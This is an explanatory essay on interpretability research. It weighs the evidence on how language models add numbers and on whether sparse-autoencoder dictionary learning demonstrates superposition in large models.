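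GPT-2-XL had been fine-tuned on these sums, which might have changed how it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without this fine-tuning. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%. In GPT-J, they replaced the activations for one of the numbers with those the helix formula gives for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new sum. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the complete activations from a run on the other number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, which is evidence that the formula does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

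The helix captures only part of what GPT-J represents about numbers. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the errors of models whose internals they couldn't inspect. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was always a multiple of 10, and for PaLM-2 this was true 87% of the time. The researchers hypothesise that these models rely on waves too. In the table above, 85 is the most likely wrong answer among those of about the right size, but forgetting to carry also gives 85, so the errors are compatible with waves but poor evidence for them.

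### Months and weekdays

Questions about the calendar come closest to modular addition, because the count starts again after each week or year, so six months after August is February. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, in order around circles. They then asked 49 questions about weekdays (such as "Two days from Monday is") and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both models failed when given the same problems as plain modular sums, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

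GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would get by guessing. It has the circles but can't do the sums, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can do the calculation, let alone that it does so by rotation.

In Mistral and Llama, the circles affect the answer. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day's point on the circle to another day's position and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. They also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's late layers, after subtracting everything that either input could explain alone. They suggested that the models might use something like the Clock or the Pizza.

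This natural guess was wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February.

The researchers first searched each layer for a small set of directions that carries the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap either input between two runs and get the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer worked. The model therefore combines the inputs at this point. Yet they couldn't reliably find a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

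They then swapped states between different tasks. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps worked about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions about months. In the other direction, they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model gave 14. These swaps produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. Answers such as 114 are expected because waves of period 100 or less can't separate 95 from 195, as the table above shows.

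These swaps also distinguished 3 from 15, although both mean March. A model that only rotated around a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference, because 3 and 15 are at the same point on the circle. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the swap recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the model often went wrong in converting the sum back into a month.

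None of this contradicts the interventions by Engels and colleagues. The circle represents the starting month, and changing that month changes the answer whatever method the model uses to add. But Llama-3.1-8B does not rotate August by half a turn, as one might have concluded by combining those circles with the small networks. Feucht and colleagues studied only that model, so their work does not show whether Mistral 7B also goes through ordinary addition.

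### From two waves to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that language models add with the Clock. In their account of GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then turn these into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

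Their evidence supports this outline well. The helix for the sum closely fits the state at the last position, and at some layers its nine terms do better than a general summary with 27 dimensions. They also selected 1% of GPT-J's neurons and described the input to each with a formula made of lines and waves. When they held the other neurons at their average values, these formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

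They have not identified the step that defines the Clock. They write that "we do not know the exact mechanism they use to do so", and only hypothesise that the model applies the trigonometric identities from Nanda and colleagues' network. They nevertheless treat the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. It isn't compelling, because the Pizza would also produce waves for the sum, and so would a large enough table of remembered sums if the model stored its answers in the usual format for numbers. If "Clock" only means that the model takes circles as input and produces a circle as output, the claim is true but also covers the Pizza.

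Nanda and colleagues' network multiplied waves in its attention layer, but GPT-J combines the numbers mainly in feed-forward layers, which have no such direct way to multiply. The Pizza therefore deserves at least as much attention as the Clock as a candidate. An obvious next step would be to run Zhong and colleagues' tests for telling the two apart.

Llama-3.1-8B is different again because its feed-forward layers have a gate. Each neuron computes two quantities from the incoming state, passes one through a smooth relative of the ReLU, and multiplies the two. This gives the model an easy way to multiply, and Feucht and colleagues studied how the model uses it in addition. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling only the layer's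 other neurons reduced it to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. We can picture each neuron's output as an arrow on the circle for its period, with a length that depends on the inputs. In the example of four hours after 18:00, the arrows on each circle add up to an arrow pointing towards 22. Disabling only the two neurons with period 2 made the model more likely to choose the numbers next to the right answer. Similarly, in the table for 36 + 59, the wave of period 2 does the most to keep the values for 94 and 96 low.

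In questions about the calendar and the clock, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through the gate and the other through the second quantity, then multiply them. This looks much like the products in the Clock algorithm. For ordinary sums, however, every neuron mixes both inputs in both quantities, so the resemblance is weakest for the task that Kantamneni and Tegmark set out to explain.

Feucht and colleagues also used the waves to steer the model towards other sums, and it usually gave the intended answer. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and they acknowledge that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

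### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and argued that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. Each important neuron follows a simple rule and slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and enough of these rules combined produce the right answer. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

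In Llama3-8B, the researchers first found a circuit that recovered 96% of the whole model's performance, measured by how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score. This isn't the same as getting 96% of the sums right, since a close second is still wrong. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of these to at least one rule from a list the researchers had drawn up by inspecting neurons. They admit that the list reflects what people find easy to recognise.

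The interventions support the claim that the model uses these rules. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply to it.

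They call Zhou and colleagues' waves only a partial view of the mechanism. But many of the rules are also waves. "The first number is even" has a period of 2, and "the result is between 150 and 180" is the sort of broad hump that long waves produce. One of Feucht and colleagues' neurons fits both descriptions. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other quantity is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. That is a heuristic, but the same neuron also supplies one of the arrows on the circle of period 5.

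To this extent the two accounts describe different levels: the rules describe what single neurons do, and the waves describe their combined effect. But the accounts conflict over whether the neurons form a coordinated group at all. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of unrelated rules, whereas the trigonometric account requires neurons of the same period to fit together so that their arrows point to the correct answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that no single rule covers well.

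One experiment could separate the possibilities by disabling every neuron with a period of 10 and comparing how much the score for 95 falls on two sums with that answer, such as 36 + 59 and 47 + 48.

- If the model uses the Clock, the lost contribution depends only on the sum, so both scores should fall equally.
- If it uses the Pizza, the contribution also depends on the difference between the numbers. The formula gives a factor of 0.59 for 36 and 59 and 0.95 for 47 and 48, so 47 + 48 should lose more.
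- If it uses unrelated rules, the losses should depend on which neurons each pair happens to activate, and they needn't follow either formula.

One pair of sums would prove little, but the formulas predict the pattern across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. An equal fall wouldn't quite establish that the model uses the Clock, because a set of rules that respond only to the result would produce one too. Researchers would also need to check that the neurons take their inputs from the two separate numbers, not from a sum that an earlier layer has computed.

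Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the rules develop in Pythia-6.9B. The rules appear gradually during training, with no sign that they replace an earlier method, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its sums before it computed them. But the earliest version of Pythia-6.9B that Nikankin and colleagues examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, could already do arithmetic fairly well, so they would have missed any earlier method that had disappeared by then.

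### The verdict on the small-network mechanism

The table shows how each study does on the five requirements for establishing that a possible mechanism is the actual one.

| Study | Parts found | Best intervention | Share accounted for | Rivals | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Waves in numbers and scores | Filtering gave the predicted kinds of error | 99.7% of sums right, 5.9% without long waves | Clock and Pizza both fit | Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, numbers up to 260 |
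| Engels and colleagues | Circles of days and months | Moving a day round its circle | In early layers, nearly the effect of the whole state | Clock, Pizza and ordinary addition all fit | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Helices for inputs and sum | Replacing a number with its fitted helix | About 75%, from formulas for 1% of neurons | Combining step not isolated | Mainly GPT-J, numbers up to 99 |
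| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons that follow simple rules | Disabling the rules that apply to a problem | 96% of the correct answer's relative score | Waves could underlie many of the rules | Four models, numbers up to 1,000 at most |
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons in groups by period | Swapping states between tasks | 86% of sums right with only these neurons in layer 18, against 95% | Direct rotation by months ruled out | Llama-3.1-8B |

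There is strong evidence that language models represent numbers with waves, and good evidence that several of them use the waves to add short numbers. When different teams intervened in different models, the answers changed as we would expect if the models were adding with waves. We can give how-actually explanations at this level of detail. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gives the right month partly because it computes an ordinary sum with waves based on the number ten.

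The further claim, that these models combine the waves as the small networks do, is still a how-possibly explanation. Nobody in these studies isolated the trigonometric identities in a language model. In the one case that involved the small network's own task, Llama-3.1-8B solved it by a different method. The work on small networks was very useful in leading researchers to look for waves, but it was a poor guide to the periods, to where the waves come from and to how the model handles questions that wrap round.

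All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, Llama-3.1-8B, is from 2024 and was small for its time. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists outside the model they studied.

Every study also used numbers short enough for the model to treat each input and answer as a single token, which makes them more like the symbols in a modular network. Gemma-2-9B, a model from 2024, splits every number into its digits, so it has to combine a 3 and a 6 into 36 before it can place the number on a helix, or else work digit by digit. For models like this, a better toy model may be the small transformer that Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained on ordinary six-digit addition in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They worked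 out its algorithms and copied its weights into a larger network, which then reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction. Ordinary six-digit addition is at least closer to what we want to explain in a language model, but we can't infer what a network would learn from text by studying one that was given its circuit by copying.

When a model writes out its working, what needs to be explained changes again. The model can add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and read its own text before continuing, so no single pass has to produce the whole sum. It could still use waves to get the 15, but it would do the carrying in the written text.

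## Does dictionary learning show superposition in large models?

Researchers who study arithmetic in a language model can list in advance what they are looking for, such as the numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody has a list of everything else the model represents, so the toy model of superposition is hard to test on a language model. Dictionary learning is an attempt to get that list from the model itself.

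### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder takes the activations x and calculates a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

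Training sets the directions, the encoder's weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ. Researchers often call an entry a latent, which usefully leaves open whether it matches a feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a large model, training reduces the average over many activations of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

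The penalty also determines which description training favours when more than one fits the activations. In the toy model's pentagon, five features share two dimensions, and features 1 and 3, each at a strength of 1, together produce a point in the direction of feature 2. If every direction has length 1, feature 2 alone would produce the same point at a strength of 0.62. The correct description has a penalty of 2λ and the incorrect one 0.62λ, so training favours the incorrect one. This does little harm if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together. The method therefore depends on the features being sparse, which is part of what we want to find out.

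In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose a sparse autoencoder over stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums, partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. The autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the model's feed-forward layers, so it should be about as good as those layers at extracting features.

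### An argument with a missing premise

Dictionary learning seems to support this argument:

1. If a model stores its features in superposition, a large sparse dictionary should recover directions that people can interpret.
2. Large sparse dictionaries do recover such directions.
3. Therefore, the model stores its features in superposition.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless interpretable directions would be unlikely without superposition. The odds calculation for rival mechanisms uses the probability of finding such directions both with and without superposition, and the argument includes only the first.

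That second probability can be high. Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions represents ten colours and ten shapes, each along its own direction and all at right angles, so there is no superposition. Every input has one colour and one shape. Now suppose we train a dictionary with 100 latents on this layer. It could represent a red square with a "red" latent and a "square" latent, for a penalty of 2λ, or with a single "red square" latent pointing halfway between the two directions, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the single latent, and the encoder can easily compute when to activate it. We would end up with 100 perfectly interpretable latents in 20 dimensions.

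Researchers choose the number of latents before training starts, so that number is not evidence of superposition. Interpretable latents might also reflect regularities in the text that would survive in almost any network, or a scoring method that is too lenient.

Researchers who use dictionary learning often present superposition as a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues do so, and describe dictionary learning as the natural approach for anyone who accepts the hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still explains the method with a sentence that begins "If superposition is real".

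### A language model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron is equivalent to the latent. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random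 start, had a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

The researchers picked this latent because Arabic script is easy to recognise, so they also tested more typical latents. One researcher scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

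A latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them, so if a latent that responds to Arabic also makes the model predict Arabic, the autoencoder's training can't have produced that match. The match is good evidence that the model uses what the latent picks out. But it isn't specific to superposition, because our latent for red squares could pass the same test.

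The Arabic latent also slightly changes the scores of many unrelated tokens, which bears more directly on superposition. Bricken and colleagues compared the two transformers and found that the effects on Arabic tokens agreed, but the small effects on other tokens were largely uncorrelated. They suspect that the model would do better without these small effects but can't avoid them because its directions overlap. Interference should produce this pattern, but random leftovers from training might produce a similar one.

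### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on the activations halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

Many latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

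They also steered the model by fixing latents above their normal maximums. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A third latent responds to functions that add numbers. When they set it to five times its maximum and gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

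Random damage would hardly ever produce such a specific effect. However, the strengths are far outside the normal range, so the intervention might work through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem by also setting latents to zero on ordinary inputs. In one input, John says he wants to be alone. Of the two latents that most favoured "sad" over "happy" as a description of his feelings, one responded to a wish for solitude and the other to sadness.

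Larger dictionaries gave finer distinctions. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had also seen this splitting, and they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. The example of colours and shapes suggests that the splitting could instead come from the choice of dictionary size. For the same layer, a dictionary with 20 latents would find the colours and shapes, while one with 100 would find their combinations.

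Some latents in the larger dictionaries do seem to be new. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model can name all of them. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that giving a latent to a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million. The other 65% of its latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

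### Networks that have learned nothing

If interpretable latents come from what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should not have them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

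A language model describes what activates each latent, and the latent's score measures how well that description picks out the text on which the latent is active. In the larger models, latents from trained and random networks got similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Words are sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D squeezes it into fewer dimensions. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces WDz, which is still a squeezed version of the same sparse list. (Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their activations look sparser than the input, and they leave open which effect matters more.) Dictionary learning could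 therefore correctly detect superposition in the activations even though training did not produce it. In the toy model, by contrast, training arranged the features to limit interference.

Defenders of dictionary learning can point to a difference that the scores didn't capture. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or very few, while latents in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, they found many single-token latents and couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models may well contain meaningful features, and object only to treating a high average score as proof.

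I think the defence succeeds for latents like the one for programming errors, which responds to many different tokens and changes the output as predicted. It does not support a claim based on average scores.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the language model. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders exactly as many latents as there were features. When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none, despite explaining about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other types between 7% and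 9%, mostly the most common features.

These activations were constructed to be in superposition, so a dictionary's failure to find a model's features would be poor evidence against superposition. Finding them is not good evidence for superposition either.

For the second test, they used two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared normal dictionaries with three kinds that had random parts. In the first kind, the directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. The table gives results for Gemma, with a column for each of two types of autoencoder. The editing score measures whether researchers can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

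| Dictionary | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The dictionaries with directions close to random also scored nearly as high as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). Even fixed random directions could do as well as trained ones at detecting a concept from a single latent. With 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

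"Close to random" understates how much these directions could learn, though. The rule required a cosine of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point, where 1 means no change. A direction can meet this rule and still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the start. That is large compared with the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so a direction could still learn a lot. The fixed dictionaries are a better test of pure chance, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

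Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate dictionaries, not a rejection of the method, and that seems right. They have shown that several standard scores provide very little evidence, but a dictionary that greatly outperformed the random ones would provide much more.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a model has one definite set of features, separate attempts to find it should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent across starting weights than TopK ones.

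Each run might be finding a different part of one longer list of features. If the runs drew 131,000 features at random from one true list, an overlap of 30% would imply a list of about 440,000. Since dictionaries find common features more reliably than rare ones, the list would have to be even longer. A longer list would be compatible with what Templeton and colleagues found about rare concepts. But two arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations could also overlap by 30%, so we can't tell from the overlap alone which has happened. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat a dictionary as a useful way of decomposing activations rather than as a list of what the model uses.

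Larger dictionaries do more than add entries to smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and found that latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. A latent for Rosalind Franklin, for example, might be a sum of latents for chemistry, Britain and famous women, just as a latent for red squares would be a sum of latents for red and square.

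Leask and colleagues allow that dictionaries may still be useful tools, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. That is good advice for steering a model, but in giving it they concede the point that matters for superposition, which is that the number of latents can't be a count of features if many latents are combinations.

The sparsity penalty can also stop a latent from activating on some inputs it should respond to. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short", so both should be active on "short". The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by adding the S direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now has an exception unrelated to how the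 model represents the letter.

Bricken and colleagues saw similar gaps in the latent for Arabic script. It did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a different latent for Arabic was active in exactly those places. They interpret this as several latents together covering Arabic script, which is reasonable as long as researchers look at the whole group. Someone who relied on one latent to detect Arabic would miss those cases.

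Without further assumptions, an autoencoder that learns only from activations can't reliably separate features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. Adjusting the penalty can't fix this. Researchers would have to intervene, or find unusual text in which only one of the features is present.

### The part that dictionaries leave out

All three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues explained 58% in Gemma using fixed random directions. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result with random directions makes 65% less impressive.

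To measure how much the missing part matters to the model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in their one-layer model with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and an autoencoder with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. The researchers expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain should need more latents than the last.

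Some of the reconstruction error probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would find, since larger dictionaries found rarer concepts. But the error would also include anything that isn't a sparse sum of directions. We can't infer how much of the remaining error is of this second kind from improvements in reconstruction, because a large enough dictionary can approximate almost any shape with many short pieces.

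### Evidence that needs no dictionary

Researchers can also start from features they already know. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found many features represented by sparse combinations of neurons, which they interpreted as superposition. In middle layers, some neurons each seemed dedicated to a single feature.

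Probing avoids the problems with learned dictionaries, because the researchers chose the features and labelled the text themselves. The results support the idea that some layers share neurons between features much more than others do. But the probes covered only 100 features, far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer, so they can't by themselves show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

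Liu, Liu and Gore took another route in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Besides their toy models, they examined the vectors that open language models use to score each possible next token. A typical model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so these vectors have to overlap. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be less than

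(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. If overlaps cause most of the model's errors, doubling the width should roughly halve the part of the loss that depends on width. Liu, Liu and Gore report that the overlaps and the loss of the open models both fit this pattern approximately.

The overlap alone is weak evidence, since the formula guarantees it and random vectors have about the same amount. The connection with loss is more interesting because the theory's prediction could have failed. Still, wider models usually have more layers and more training data, and other theories also predict that loss falls as a power law. The result makes superposition a good candidate for explaining why larger models do better, but it doesn't show that interference causes the improvement.

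The token vectors are also a special case because only one token comes next, so the model never needs to represent two of them as true at once. In the toy model, several features can be present together, and when they are in superposition, the interference between them increases the model's error.

### Which models researchers can examine

To train a dictionary, researchers need a model's activations. Companies that sell access to their strongest models generally give customers the output but not the activations. Anthropic's own researchers could therefore study Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's could study GPT-4, while Heap, Korznikov, Paulo and their colleagues worked with models that anyone can download.

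The most impressive latents come from Sonnet, but the serious tests, which used random networks and random dictionaries, covered only models with at most 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat those tests on Sonnet. Anthropic also hasn't published Sonnet's size, so readers can't calculate the ratio of latents to dimensions in its dictionaries.

The models are also old. Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model in early 2024, and the strongest systems in use in late 2026 are several generations newer. Even Korznikov and colleagues used two models from 2024 in their 2026 work. They could train each dictionary in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so outsiders with more money could run the same comparisons on much larger open models. For the strongest closed models, the companies would have to run the comparisons themselves or give outside researchers access.

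### Four claims about superposition

"Large models use superposition" combines several claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Language models very likely represent more features than they have dimensions if we count every property that a model can distinguish, because a model's tokens alone outnumber its dimensions. The claim is plausible but unproven if we count only features that are not combinations of others. Dictionary learning can't settle this until researchers can tell a feature from a combination of features, and Leask and colleagues' results suggest that they often can't.

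There is good evidence that many features are sparse and approximately linear. Adding a single direction can change a model's output specifically and predictably, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't use that direction. But the autoencoder is built to represent activations as sparse sums of directions, so its success can't show that all features have this form. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network places 113 numbers on five circles, which need only ten dimensions. A sparse dictionary with 113 latents could give each number its own latent, reconstruct the activations perfectly, and have a lower sparsity penalty than the circles' coordinates would. Each latent would be easy to interpret, but the list of latents wouldn't show that the network adds by rotation.

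Large models probably don't have the toy model's geometry of pentagons and other regular shapes. In Sonnet, latents for related things point in similar directions, so the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is closer to the one for Alcatraz than to the one for Yosemite. Bricken and colleagues concluded that real superposition is denser and more structured than in the toy models, because real features are correlated and often lead to similar predictions.

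The last claim is that superposition explains why neurons respond to unrelated things, the puzzle the toy models were meant to solve. The latent for Arabic fits this claim well, since it draws on many neurons that also respond to other things. But Bricken and colleagues themselves describe how a neuron can come to respond to several things without superposition.

Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated contexts. Nothing is in superposition,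 because the model can't tell those two contexts apart. When the researchers tried to build language models without superposition, individual neurons likewise still responded to unrelated things.

For neurons in large models, then, superposition is still a how-possibly explanation, though a very good one. The closest equivalent of the absolute-value network experiment would be to retrain a language model on text in which certain features are rarer, and check whether the neurons that had represented only those features now also represent others.
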